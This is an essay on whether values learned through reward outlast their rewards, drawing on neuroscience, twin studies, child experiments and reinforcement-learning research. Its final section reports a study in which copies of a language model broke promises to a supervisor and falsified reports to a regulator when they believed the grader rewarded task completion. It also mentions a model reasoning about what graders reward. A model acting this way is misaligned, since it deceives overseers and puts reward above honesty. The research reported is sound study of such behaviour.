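The researcher Beren Millidge has proposed that empathy starts as spillover. A child likes being hugged, and her brain represents "I am being hugged" and "he is being hugged" in similar ways, so some of the value of the first attaches to the second. If so, concern for others derives from rewards that were originally about oneself. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replies that the spillover would not last. Tofu and feta look alike, but someone who dislikes tofu won't keep disliking feta because of the resemblance once they have tasted it. Similarly, a child who sees someone else hugged doesn't feel the hug, and would soon learn the difference.

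A commenter suggested that children might learn to care about other people because they depend on them. Byrnes answered that people drop other things they learned as children when their circumstances change. For example, he wasn't allowed to drive as a boy, but he began driving as soon as he was old enough. He sees no reason why adults would keep caring about their parents' happiness merely because they once needed their parents to be well. His reply is slightly hasty, since some learned values do outlast their rewards, but anyone who thinks compassion began as self-interest still has to explain why it persisted.

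Byrnes's own explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of reward function. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, and "non-behaviorist" if it also depends on what the agent is thinking. *Social drives 1* (2025) gives an example of the second kind. Somebody important makes a confusing remark, and an hour later the listener realises it was a compliment and feels a rush of pleasure, although nothing outside their head has just changed.

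To show the difference this makes, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will get into the eye of an alien so far away that no signal from it could ever reach him, but 100,000 people will never catch HIV. Nobody will know. He presses it. Omega returns each day with a worse deal, and Byrnes refuses on the tenth day, when the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his wife.

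If only outward events could reward Byrnes, he would seem to have little reason to refuse to press the button, since the earlier presses went well and he would never see the aliens die. He contrasts himself with an AI in training that breaks small rules without getting caught, is rewarded for the results, and so learns to break larger ones. He says he differs because he knows the aliens would suffer, and the thought of their suffering is as immediately unpleasant as a stubbed toe. As an invented example, suppose the bubble tea is worth 1 to him and the thought of the dead planet is worth −50. Pressing the button then scores −49 for him, but 1 for a learner that only outward events can reward.

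In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a way for innate circuits to respond to a thought about aliens. On this account, the brainstem contains crude detectors for things like faces, voices and human touch, and a second detector learns from their output which thoughts go with the presence of a person. It learns only when the crude detectors are responding, but it keeps working when nobody is there, so a thought about an absent friend or a faceless alien can set it off. Other circuits then treat any feeling that comes with the thought as the other person's feeling. If that person seems to be a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their pain is unpleasant. If they seem to be an enemy, the reverse is true.

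This account requires learning to pause when nobody is present. Otherwise, each time Byrnes thought of the aliens, his brain would treat its response as an error and reduce it, because nothing about them sets off the crude detectors. At a learning rate of 0.5, the −50 would shrink to −25, then to −12.5, and after six thoughts to about −0.8. The bubble tea would then matter more to him than the planet. Byrnes thinks that fear of spiders needs similar protection, since otherwise people could feel better about a spider by closing their eyes, and would eventually learn not to mind spiders they couldn't see.

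Byrnes is confident about the crude detectors and the learned ones, but calls the compassion circuit much more speculative. Some evidence from animals supports the idea of such a circuit. Asterisk mentions that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that helps make isolation unpleasant. Rats will also free a trapped rat, though only one they feel friendly towards. But as Byrnes says, a rat might do this just because it likes the sound of a contented squeak, which would be an outward reward.

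How people actually behave is another difficulty. One commenter objected that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little compassion for them. Another suspected that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep pressing Omega's button, and thought that much of what looks like kindness comes from needing other people and fearing punishment. Byrnes largely agreed. He wanted to show only that such compassion is possible, not how common it is. His example therefore doesn't show how much ordinary decency is directly rewarding.

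Most people who, like Byrnes, would refuse the last deal would probably still refuse if Omega also promised to erase their memory as soon as they pressed the button. Like Yudkowsky's mother, they care about the outcome and not just about sparing themselves an unpleasant thought. People do sometimes act only to avoid such thoughts, though. Byrnes notes that the easiest way to stop feeling bad about a suffering friend is to look away and think about something else, and he finds it more puzzling that people don't always do this.

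### Whether a stand-in is a means

Innate circuits respond to sugar on the tongue or to a face-like shape, while people say they value cake, friends and justice. One could therefore object that everything people value as a concept is only a stand-in for the crude sign that a circuit detects. If a stand-in counts as a means, hardly any human value is directly rewarding, and the leftover argument applies to most of the values that seemed exempt from it.

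The same reasoning would apply to the crude signs themselves. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a model in which the taste of salt water gives an estimate of how much sodium it will provide. The estimate starts at an innate value and changes with experience. Sweetness could signal energy in a similar way. But people who buy diet cola want the sweetness without the energy, so they can't want it as a means to energy.

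Friendship is a harder case. Suppose Ruth met Dan at school, where his grin and voice set off her innate detectors, and she came to care about him. Twenty years later he lives in New Zealand and they communicate only by letter, so her detectors have no face or voice to respond to. When he writes that he has recovered from a serious illness, she is delighted.

If Dan were a means to smiling faces and friendly voices, Ruth should be willing to replace him with a better means, just as the shopper would take a bus if the car didn't start. A video of a laughing stranger would supply both and arrive faster than a letter, but it wouldn't console her if Dan died.

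Even macaques may see what they love as irreplaceable. The neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone told Harvard Medicine News about macaque mothers whose newborn babies she had removed for research. Some adopted a soft toy and carried it for weeks or months. One had held her toy since the morning of the birth, and when Livingstone tried to return her baby later that day, she kept the toy. It looks as if softness determined which object the mother bonded with, and she then wanted that object rather than softness in general. But this was a single observation, and she may have kept the toy because it was softer than the baby.

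Suppose Ruth learns on Monday that, starting Tuesday, a medicine she needs will stop her from taking any pleasure in Dan's happiness. If he were only a means to that pleasure, she would have no reason on Monday to send him money that will arrive on Wednesday. As a real friend, she would still send it, so her concern for Dan passes the persistence test. It survives the news that his happiness will no longer bring her any reward.

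Byrnes thinks that people soon unlearn desires that stop predicting reward, so Ruth's desire might not survive a year on the medicine, and she might gradually stop writing. But a desire can depend on something without being for the sake of it. Ruth would also stop caring about Dan if she lost her memory, but she doesn't care about him for the sake of her memory.

People also overrule their detectors. Byrnes counts concern for the suffering of teddy bears as a false alarm. A woman might wince when a dog tears one apart, but she won't seek help for it, because she knows the bear feels nothing. If she wanted only to avoid whatever sets off the detector, the bear would matter to her as much as a child.

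For most people who want a slice of cake, by contrast, the cake is mostly a means to its taste. They would lose interest if they heard that it tasted of cardboard, and would happily accept another cake that tasted the same. So being a stand-in doesn't settle whether something is a means, and each value has to be tested separately.

### Which values are directly rewarding

Premise 2 is true of Ruth's concern for Dan if "led to reward" includes triggering reward, but false if it means that Dan's happiness mattered because it led to something else that was rewarding. The same goes for sweetness, relief from pain and an infant's comfort in touch, although people hardly have to learn to value these.

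Ruth had to learn who Dan was, so her concern for him is both learned and directly rewarding. The temporal-difference rule does not allow this combination, because under that rule the light never becomes rewarding in itself. In Byrnes's account, a learned detector can trigger the reward circuitry, so the thought of Dan's recovery can produce its own reward signal. If he is roughly right, this group includes much of what people care about most, such as the happiness of their children and friends. He thinks the wish for their approval also belongs in this group, and he traces it to the same circuit as compassion.

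Money, qualifications and most careers are probably valued as instrumental leftovers, since people usually want them at first for what they bring. Generosity could be a leftover or could be rewarding in itself, depending on whether a person learned it from praise or from the pleasure of seeing others happy.

Justice is probably a mixture. People may punish a thief because they sympathise with the victim and believe that punishment prevents theft. A commenter on *Social drives 2* points out that this can't explain why people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes. The commenter suggests that people may be extending a habit they learned from harmful offences, or that they may have some further motive. If it is only a habit, their disapproval of the clothes is closer to a leftover than their anger at the thief is.

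## Values that may not come from reward learning

A man who gets angry at someone for wearing the wrong clothes may never have gained anything from it. He may have been born with a dislike of oddity, picked up the attitude from his father, or adopted it because a teacher told him to. Premise 1 is that people learn all their values by reinforcement from innate reward circuits. If reward played no part in how he came to have this attitude, that premise is false.

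### A circuit for the fear of death

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) supports premise 1 by arguing that genes could not supply most values directly. Turner's example is the fear of death. Babies have no concept of death. Children form one over several years, from seeing dead birds, losing grandparents and hearing stories, and the brain cells that come to represent it probably differ from child to child. Genes therefore can't contain a wiring plan that connects those cells to a fear circuit, which would be the obvious way for evolution to make people fear death. Turner compares this to the difficulty of finding the part of a trained neural network that represents trees.

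Genes can attach reward to sweetness in a way that they can't attach it to honesty, because everyone's taste receptors are on the tongue and their nerves lead to much the same place in the brain. But even if Turner is right, the argument shows only that people have to acquire honesty, not that they acquire it by reinforcement.

On his website, Turner ends by asking why people almost always care about other people if genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about people. Byrnes's crude detectors for faces and voices are one possible answer. A commenter suggested another, using trees as a deliberately silly example. Genes could encode the equivalent of a few pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect a circuit to whichever cells responded most strongly to them. This might work for things with a typical appearance, but it is harder to see which pictures would identify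 death, since a dead animal can look much like a sleeping one.

Another commenter pointed out that evolution did not have to start from scratch. Long before animals had complex brains, they had circuits that kept track of needs such as food and mating and traded them off against each other. When newer circuits evolved, genes had to link them to the older ones at only a few points, mainly through signals from the body. A child who feels hungry before dinner and full afterwards can learn that dinner matters to her hunger, so no gene has to locate her concept of dinner. Turner said that considerations like this made him less certain, but he did not see how bodily signals would make it easier to produce love for one's family. (He thought genes might manage that anyway, because relatives are usually close enough to see and hear.)

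This reply supports premise 1 more than it weakens it. If the child learns from fullness that dinner is good, then fullness functions as a reward signal, and the commenter suggested that the line between sensory and reward signals may be blurry.

### Twins

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks shard theory, in which crude innate rewards build up all later values, comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. In *The heritability of human values*, he points out that even the strictest behaviourists accepted a few innate rewards. He also thinks Turner's argument would rule out traits that did evolve. Genes don't contain a picture of a finished spine either, but evolution produced spines because genes that happened to build better ones spread.

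Miller is right about evolution, but this doesn't answer Turner's argument. A gene can reliably affect the spine because the spine develops in the same place in every embryo, whereas where a concept forms depends on learning.

A commenter on Miller's essay defended a division of labour between genes and learning by estimating how much each has to specify. Describing the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions. People have only about 25,000 genes, but the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. This is a good reason to think people learn most of the details of what they want, but it doesn't rule out a few dozen innate values, which might require very little genetic information.

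Miller's main evidence comes from behaviour genetics. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up in the same home. If identical twins are more alike, genes probably explain the gap, and since the gap reflects only half of the genetic variation, a simple estimate doubles it:

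heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports that the correlation for "reward dependence" (roughly, how strongly a person responds to approval and affection) was 0.45 between identical twins and 0.30 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 0.30, while the study's fuller statistical model gave 0.36.

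Heritability estimates for values fall in a similar range and above it. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, found statistically significant estimates from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. The family environment that twins share generally had weaker effects than genes.

Two studies of children show how much the estimates vary. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, asked 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and many of their parents, how much they resembled people with various aims. Genes accounted for 47 per cent of the differences in how much the children valued achievement, 40 per cent for caring about people close to them, 12 per cent for pleasure, and no detectable share for security. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*,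 had 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins sort cartoons by how important the activity in each was to them. They found no genetic effect on valuing excitement or independence, whereas Kandler and colleagues found one for both.

Twin studies may also overestimate heritability, because they assume that the environments of identical twins are no more alike, in ways that affect the trait, than those of fraternal twins. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* reports that the heritability of behavioural problems was 58 per cent in twin studies but 6 per cent when estimated from people's DNA.

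Even a high figure wouldn't refute premise 1, because genes could affect values by changing how strongly people respond to rewards. Suppose Ana's brain gives praise a reward of 10 and Bea's gives it 5, and both girls are praised shortly after they share their toys. Under the temporal-difference rule, with a discount factor of 0.9, the value of sharing settles at 9 for Ana and 4.5 for Bea. An identical twin of Ana's who received the same praise would also end up at 9. Researchers would find that valuing generosity was heritable, even though there was no gene specifically for generosity. Turner makes a similar point about mathematical ability, which seems to be heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have built in any mathematics.

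Some evidence fits this picture. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that people who value excitement may be born with a temperament that makes them need more of it. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) calculated a score from the genetic variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. Its correlation with people's values rose and fell regularly around a circle that places compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. A general temperament therefore seems to affect many values at once, but this doesn't show that it acts through the reward circuits.

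Genes can also change which rewards a child receives. A cheerful baby gets more smiles, and an identical twin with the same temperament will get them too. Kandler and colleagues warn that twin studies count such effects partly as genetic.

Low heritability would not support premise 1 either. If everyone inherited the same fear of death, its heritability would be zero, because there would be no differences between people for genes to explain.

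Miller's critique has more force against the common view that these rewards come mainly from parents' praise. If children learned kindness that way, those with the same parents should resemble each other more than their genes would predict. But Kandler and colleagues found that what parents passed on through the environment explained, on average, only about 1 per cent of the differences in children's values. Praise might still matter if parents praise their children differently, or if the praise that counts comes from friends. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* did find that parents pass on authoritarian attitudes partly through the environment, but do not pass on a preference for some groups to dominate others in this way.

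### Plastic discs

Children copy what their peers do, and they may also copy what their peers want. Rigoli describes a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct response in a task. At first, the discs made no difference to their performance. The children then watched peers receive discs but couldn't see what the peers were doing to earn them. Afterward, the discs improved the children's performance on another task.

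Rigoli thinks the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and adopted that aim as their own. Rigoli calls this "imitative incentive learning". It differs from how rats learn to work for a light that came before food, because the discs had never come with anything the children already liked. If Rigoli is right, the children acquired an end that no innate reward had followed, which premise 1 rules out.

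The other child seems to be essential. In *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation*, experimenters put bits of string and toothpicks into a cup in front of an empty chair and didn't let the child beside the chair have any. The three preschoolers tested this way still would not work for string or toothpicks. All three began to work for them after the experimenters repeated the procedure with another child in the chair.

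Social approval could still explain these results, because a child who sees adults hand discs to other children may take a disc as a sign of approval. This explanation is less likely given one experiment in which a machine delivered metal washers to another child with no adult present, and three four-year-olds still began to work for the washers. The effect lasted at least six to ten weeks.

Even with no adults present, the observer in the experiments with string and washers got nothing while a peer collected a cupful, and so may simply have wanted to be treated equally. The washers would then be a means to fairness or to joining in. Rigoli accepts that children often imitate to bond with someone, but doubts that this explains why they imitate when alone. In a 1961 experiment, Albert Bandura and colleagues showed children an adult attacking a doll. The children later attacked it when they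 were alone, although nobody had rewarded the adult. This isn't decisive, because people can want to be like someone who is absent, as when a girl practises her older sister's dance routine in an empty house.

A version of the devaluation test could help here. The children could watch their peers lose interest in the discs and throw them away. A child who wanted discs only because other children did should then stop working for them. Rigoli lists as open the related question of whether such wants fade when the child no longer sees anyone else pursuing the same thing.

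Experiments with adults have been harder to interpret. In one experiment Rigoli discusses, people chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later, first for themselves and then for a partner whose preferences they learned from feedback. When they chose for themselves again, their own preferences had moved towards the partner's. But the feedback may have worked as approval. In another experiment, people became more likely to choose a symbol after seeing someone else choose it, even without feedback. But the symbols paid money, so people may have treated the other person's choice as a hint about which symbol to pick.

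Rats don't seem to learn in this way. In *Observing a trained demonstrator influences associative appetitive learning in rats*, rats watched a trained rat respond to a light that signalled a reward. Watching changed how they behaved when they were trained themselves, but it didn't by itself make them associate the light with reward. The children in Greer and Singer-Dudek's studies may have learned in a way more characteristic of people, but studies with a handful of preschoolers can't establish that they wanted the discs for their own sake.

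### Pictures that count as rewards

Adults can treat something as a reward just because someone has told them to. Samuel McDougle and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that people can learn from new, meaningless images labelled as goals, and that this learning involves the brain's reward circuits. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, investigated the drawbacks of learning this way.

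Their participants had to learn which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct press earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, participants first saw two abstract images, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct press then produced the goal image. The image meant nothing to them before the experiment, but they could use it to learn which keys were right.

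Participants learned less well from goal images than from points, and the more goal images a block contained, the worse they did. But they were just as good at recognising a goal image when it appeared. Molinaro and Collins think people at first have to hold the goal in working memory, which leaves less capacity for learning. With practice, people may compress the goal into a simple rule they can store and apply automatically.

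A second experiment tested this idea with coloured shapes. In some blocks, one feature separated the goals from the other shapes; for example, all the goals might be filled in. In others, participants had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The 51 participants learned better when one feature was enough. Both kinds of block had the same number of goals and showed them equally often, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. People also tended to learn better in the conditions where they recognised successes faster, as one would expect if a rule had become automatic.

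These results separate two claims in premise 1. The participants learned by reinforcement, since the goal image strengthened whichever response had just produced it. But the image became a reward because of an instruction, not because innate circuits responded to it or because it had come before something they responded to.

A defender of premise 1 can ask why the participants followed the instruction. Rigoli notes that someone given a task in a laboratory may care only about feeling capable, avoiding boredom or impressing the experimenter. Filled squares would then be a means to one of these goals. Rigoli also doubts that instruction is a separate way of acquiring ends. People told to pursue something may come to associate it with approval, or may learn that the instructor wants it and copy the instructor.

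Brain signals that look like reward may reflect success at the current task, so brain activity doesn't settle the question. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. When people look for the worst, the least rewarding option is the one that fits the goal, which let the researchers separate the effects of reward from those of fit with the goal. Fit with the goal explained people's choices and brain activity better than reward did, though the researchers also found separate signals of expected reward.

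Instructed goals are poor examples of values. In many of Molinaro and Collins's blocks, the goal image changed from trial to trial, and an image that lost its label would no longer count as a success, which makes these goals the opposite of leftovers. A compressed rule might last longer, but Molinaro and Collins measured how well people learned, not whether they still cared about filled squares the next day.

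### The reward paradox

The experimenter in these studies decides what counts as a success, but nobody does this for an animal in the wild. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?* In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the environment gives the learner a reward through a special channel. For example, a program that learns to play *Ms. Pac-Man* receives the change in its score as a number. An animal receives no such number, only sensations such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out for itself how good they are.

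The usual answer is that evolution built circuits to do this. Juechems and Summerfield accept it for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but consider it incomplete. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian. A moral conviction is hard to treat as part of the environment that provides rewards.

They propose that people compare their present state with a set of desired states, or "setpoints", and that reward is the amount by which an action brings the two closer together. In a simple version with two needs, x and y are the distances from each setpoint:

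reward = √(x² + y²) before the action − √(x² + y²) after it

Suppose a hiker is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, so her total distance is 5. One unit of water reduces it to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47, for a smaller reward of 0.53, because she needs food less than water.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn new setpoints for things like financial security, health and moral worth. Suppose a vegetarian is 3 units short of her food setpoint and exactly at her moral setpoint. Eating a hamburger would remove her hunger but put her 4 units from her moral setpoint. Her total distance from her setpoints would rise from 3 to 4, so the hamburger would have a reward of −1. For an equally hungry person without that moral setpoint, the reward would be 3.

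This would explain why people work hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when completing it seems to be the only reward. It also means something learned can determine what is rewarding, as in Byrnes's account of compassion. But whether it contradicts premise 1 depends on how the vegetarian acquired her setpoint. Her friends' approval might have reinforced it, or she might have read about slaughterhouses and felt sorry for the animals. In both cases, a defender of the premise could say innate reward came first.

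### Whether innate reward is always behind it

The defender can give a similar explanation for every case in this section. Children copy their peers because they enjoy company, participants follow instructions because they like approval, and people climb mountains because they like to feel competent. Each explanation may be true, but if the defender can add another innate reward whenever a value seems to lack one, no observation could count against premise 1.

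The list of innate rewards is so flexible that there is a real danger of finding a suitable reward for almost any value. The psychologist Abraham Maslow's list of innate motives, for example, includes self-esteem, beauty, order and the fulfilment of one's talents. Rigoli classes curiosity as innate but allows that it might be better to call it acquired. Pope and Turner argued that shard theory rules out values with no plausible history of reward, such as timidity caused by tall sunflowers. But that test excludes very little if approval counts as an innate reward, because almost every value has someone's approval.

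More specific versions of premise 1 are easier to test. If children work for discs because they like the peers who had them, they should work less for discs they have seen with a child they dislike. If people learn from goal images because they want the experimenter's approval, they should learn less well when they believe nobody will see their results. Outside the laboratory, it is usually much harder to find out how someone acquired a value. Rigoli imagines a man, John, who wants to play basketball, and concedes that it is probably impossible to know whether the wish came from past praise, his friends' enthusiasm or something else.

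It may well be true that people would acquire no values without innate reward circuits, but a defender of the leftover argument needs more than that. Suppose a boy spends his evenings with his grandfather because he enjoys his company, and comes to share his grandfather's belief that one should keep promises. Reward explains why the boy was there to listen, but not why he came to care about keeping promises rather than about his grandfather's stamp collection. Unless keeping promises, or the thought of keeping them, had itself led to reward, premise 2 is false of this value, and the boy's respect for promises isn't a leftover even in the weak sense.

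## Whether artificial reinforcement learners have leftovers

Nobody can list all the rewards in a boy's upbringing, so it is hard to show that his respect for promises isn't even partly due to them. Artificial learners are easier to study because engineers choose the reward, can record each time it arrives, and can compare copies of the same learner that have had different experiences. These experiments show which things a program pursues, but not whether it wants anything in the way a person does.

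### Too many keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play a video game set in a maze with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key. Picking up a key earns no reward, so keys are useful only for opening chests.

During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the network could use every key it found. The researchers then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. If there are ten keys and five chests, five keys are useless, but the network still went out of its way to collect all ten before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests unopened.

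Collecting useless keys lowers an agent's total reward because it delays other rewards, and later rewards count for less. If the discount factor is 0.99 per step, a chest worth 1 now is worth only about 0.61 after a 50-step detour to fetch a key that opens nothing.

The network looks like a miser because it went on collecting keys it had no use for, though keys had mattered in training only because they opened chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned objective as a simple one, which is to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit a chest. They suggest that it may have learned this partly because picking up a key is more common than opening a chest.

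But unlike the miser, who as a young man knew what money would buy, the network may never have treated keys as a means. It only had to act in ways that earned reward, and in mazes where keys are scarce, chasing every key in sight works about as well as knowing what keys are for. If the network simply learned to chase keys, its key-collecting is a leftover only in the weak sense that past reward signals produced it.

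The network's learning rate was also 0 by the time of the test, so it could no longer learn. A woman who has just moved house may reach for the light switch where it was in her old flat, but nobody would conclude that she values that patch of wall, and she will stop within a few weeks. The network can't lose its habit in this way, however many useless keys it collects.

Another game in the same study shows why a learner's value function is a risky guide to what it pursues. In training, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the network usually ran past it to the end. The network had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and the coin's presence there didn't noticeably affect them. The researchers then made the wall passable.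 If the actor had been pursuing what the critic rated most highly, it should have stayed by the wall, but in all 114 cases it went straight through and kept going right, so the two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests game to find out how much experience of useless keys a network needs before it stops collecting too many. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, but some had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, networks still collected too many keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the mazes had surplus keys.

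Rare surpluses of keys have little effect on training because they barely change the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a network that collects too many keys loses 0.5 in each maze with a surplus and nothing elsewhere. If 1 maze in 100 has a surplus, the network's average score is only 0.005 below the best possible. Training never reaches a perfect average, and if it stops within 0.01 of that, it could easily leave this fault in place.

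Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing the mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the network's score. The network in the example has a regret of 0.5 in mazes with a surplus and 0 in all others. A training program that selects for high regret will keep giving this network mazes with a surplus, even if they are rare to begin with. The researchers proved that if a network's regret is at most 0.01 in every maze, its average score in any mixture of mazes will be within 0.01 of the best possible.

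In practice, this worked only if the program could measure regret accurately. When it calculated the best possible score exactly, the most flexible version of the method succeeded even when only 1 maze in 100,000 had a surplus. When it estimated that score from the highest score achieved so far, the same version did worse than ordinary training. Networks seldom did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the program underestimated the best possible score in those mazes, and therefore the regret.

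These results suggest that the networks kept collecting useless keys because they had rarely encountered any. Similarly, the girl who only played chess with her father never found out whether she loved chess or her father. The miser is harder to explain this way, because he is still learning and has spent years with far more money than he has uses for.

### Goals that outlast their rewards

The keys never brought reward directly, but the goals studied in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) did. Brown and Young trained networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. Twelve networks learned one goal each. Brown and Young then trained copies of each network on one of eight second goals, which produced 96 more networks, for 108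 in all.

Brown and Young then put each network in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes new to the networks, and ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs. The networks had been trained with only one object to find at a time, so nothing in their training required them to have consistent preferences between two.

To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each network. If A and B are the scores of two objects, the model predicts that the network will prefer the first with probability:

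P = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − B))

If one object's score is 1 higher than another's, the probability that the network reaches it first is about 0.73, and if it is 2 higher, the probability is about 0.88. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the network reached first more often in 89.7 per cent of the test pairs. The networks' choices therefore mostly fitted a single ranking, which makes it more reasonable to say that they had something like values.

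After the second stage, a network still valued what it had learned to value in the first. For example, a network that trained on red crosses and then on black rings would still place some value on redness and on crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the network came to value that feature more. It also valued the new feature less than it would have without the shared one, which resembles blocking in animals.

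Brown and Young can reproduce much of this with a simple model, partly inspired by theories of how animals learn. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's worth is the sum of its two features' values. Training on an object raises those values until its worth reaches a fixed level. The table uses invented numbers, with that level set at 4 and all features equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Worth of a red cross | Worth of a black cross |
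|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training has to add only 2 more, which it divides equally between black and cross. Black therefore reaches 1, when it would have reached 2 if the second stage had been the only training. Nothing in the second stage changes red, so it stays at 2. This imaginary network would choose a red cross, which no longer earns anything, over the black cross that has just been earning it rewards.

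The full model allows for some features being easier to learn than others. Shape generally influenced these networks more than colour did. A version of the model that ignored the order of the two stages did nearly as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences between networks. Brown and Young trained each network only once and used a single design throughout, so other kinds of learner might behave differently.

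Reaching a red cross earned the reward itself, as drinking juice does, so the value the network places on red did not start out as instrumental and is not a leftover. The network is more like Homer, who kept wanting Milky Ways after they stopped being rewarding, than like the miser.

Homer found out his mistake when he took a bite, but the second-stage mazes in these experiments contained only the new goal, so a network that had learned to find red crosses never reached one that earned no reward. Its attachment to red crosses survived untested, as the banker's longing for the sea may have. A fairer test would leave red crosses in the second-stage mazes and measure how long the network kept going to them. Brown and Young did train more networks in mazes with an extra object that earned nothing, but they used these mainly to check their model's predictions.

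### Promises that depend on the grader

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn to predict text. Later they may go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automatic process, scores their answers. A model that knows about this process could learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. A model that earns high scores just because it has learned to do its tasks well is not reward-seeking, since its beliefs about the grader do not guide what it does.

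The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed by training them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The models were copies of OpenAI's o3, taken from several points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

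Stating the grader's preference in each task's instructions would have been simpler, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that.

The researchers then gave the copies a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, a copy had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It could then keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break the promise and finish the task.

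A copy from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from early in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The difference in belief made the late copy almost ten times as likely to break its promise, but the early copy less than twice as likely.

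Training on so much text about honesty may make a model more honest whatever the text says about the grader, so the difference between the two sets of documents is more informative than either figure alone. The early copy broke fewer promises after training on either set than before. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which models could falsify reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in computer code. Later copies increasingly followed the grader over users, over OpenAI's leaders and over an invented European law. When two of these other parties conflicted, the copies' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later copies were simply better at acting on whatever the documents contained. The researchers examined several such explanations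 and none accounted for the results, though they had only one training run to study.

In the late copy, neither breaking promises nor keeping them looks like a leftover. It mostly stopped breaking promises when it believed that keeping them would earn the reward, and vice versa, just as the shopper puts down the car keys on hearing that there is no chocolate. Further training made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about reward, whereas the leftover argument might lead one to expect long experience of reward to turn means into ends. The argument does not require every means to become an end, but this is a clear case in which a great deal of reinforcement didn't have that effect.

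Højmark and colleagues do not make the comparison, but their experiment resembles the devaluation test. In both, researchers break a link between an act and something good, without letting the learner discover the change by repeating the act, and then see whether the act continues. But they break different links. Pairing food with illness makes the food worthless, although the cue still signals it. The invented documents leave reward as attractive as before and change only the model's belief about how to get it, like the news that the government has withdrawn the miser's banknotes.

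The experiment can't show whether reward is the model's final end. As Højmark and colleagues explain, a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to protect some other goal that further training would change if the model scored badly. Either way, it would break the promise under one belief and keep it under the other.

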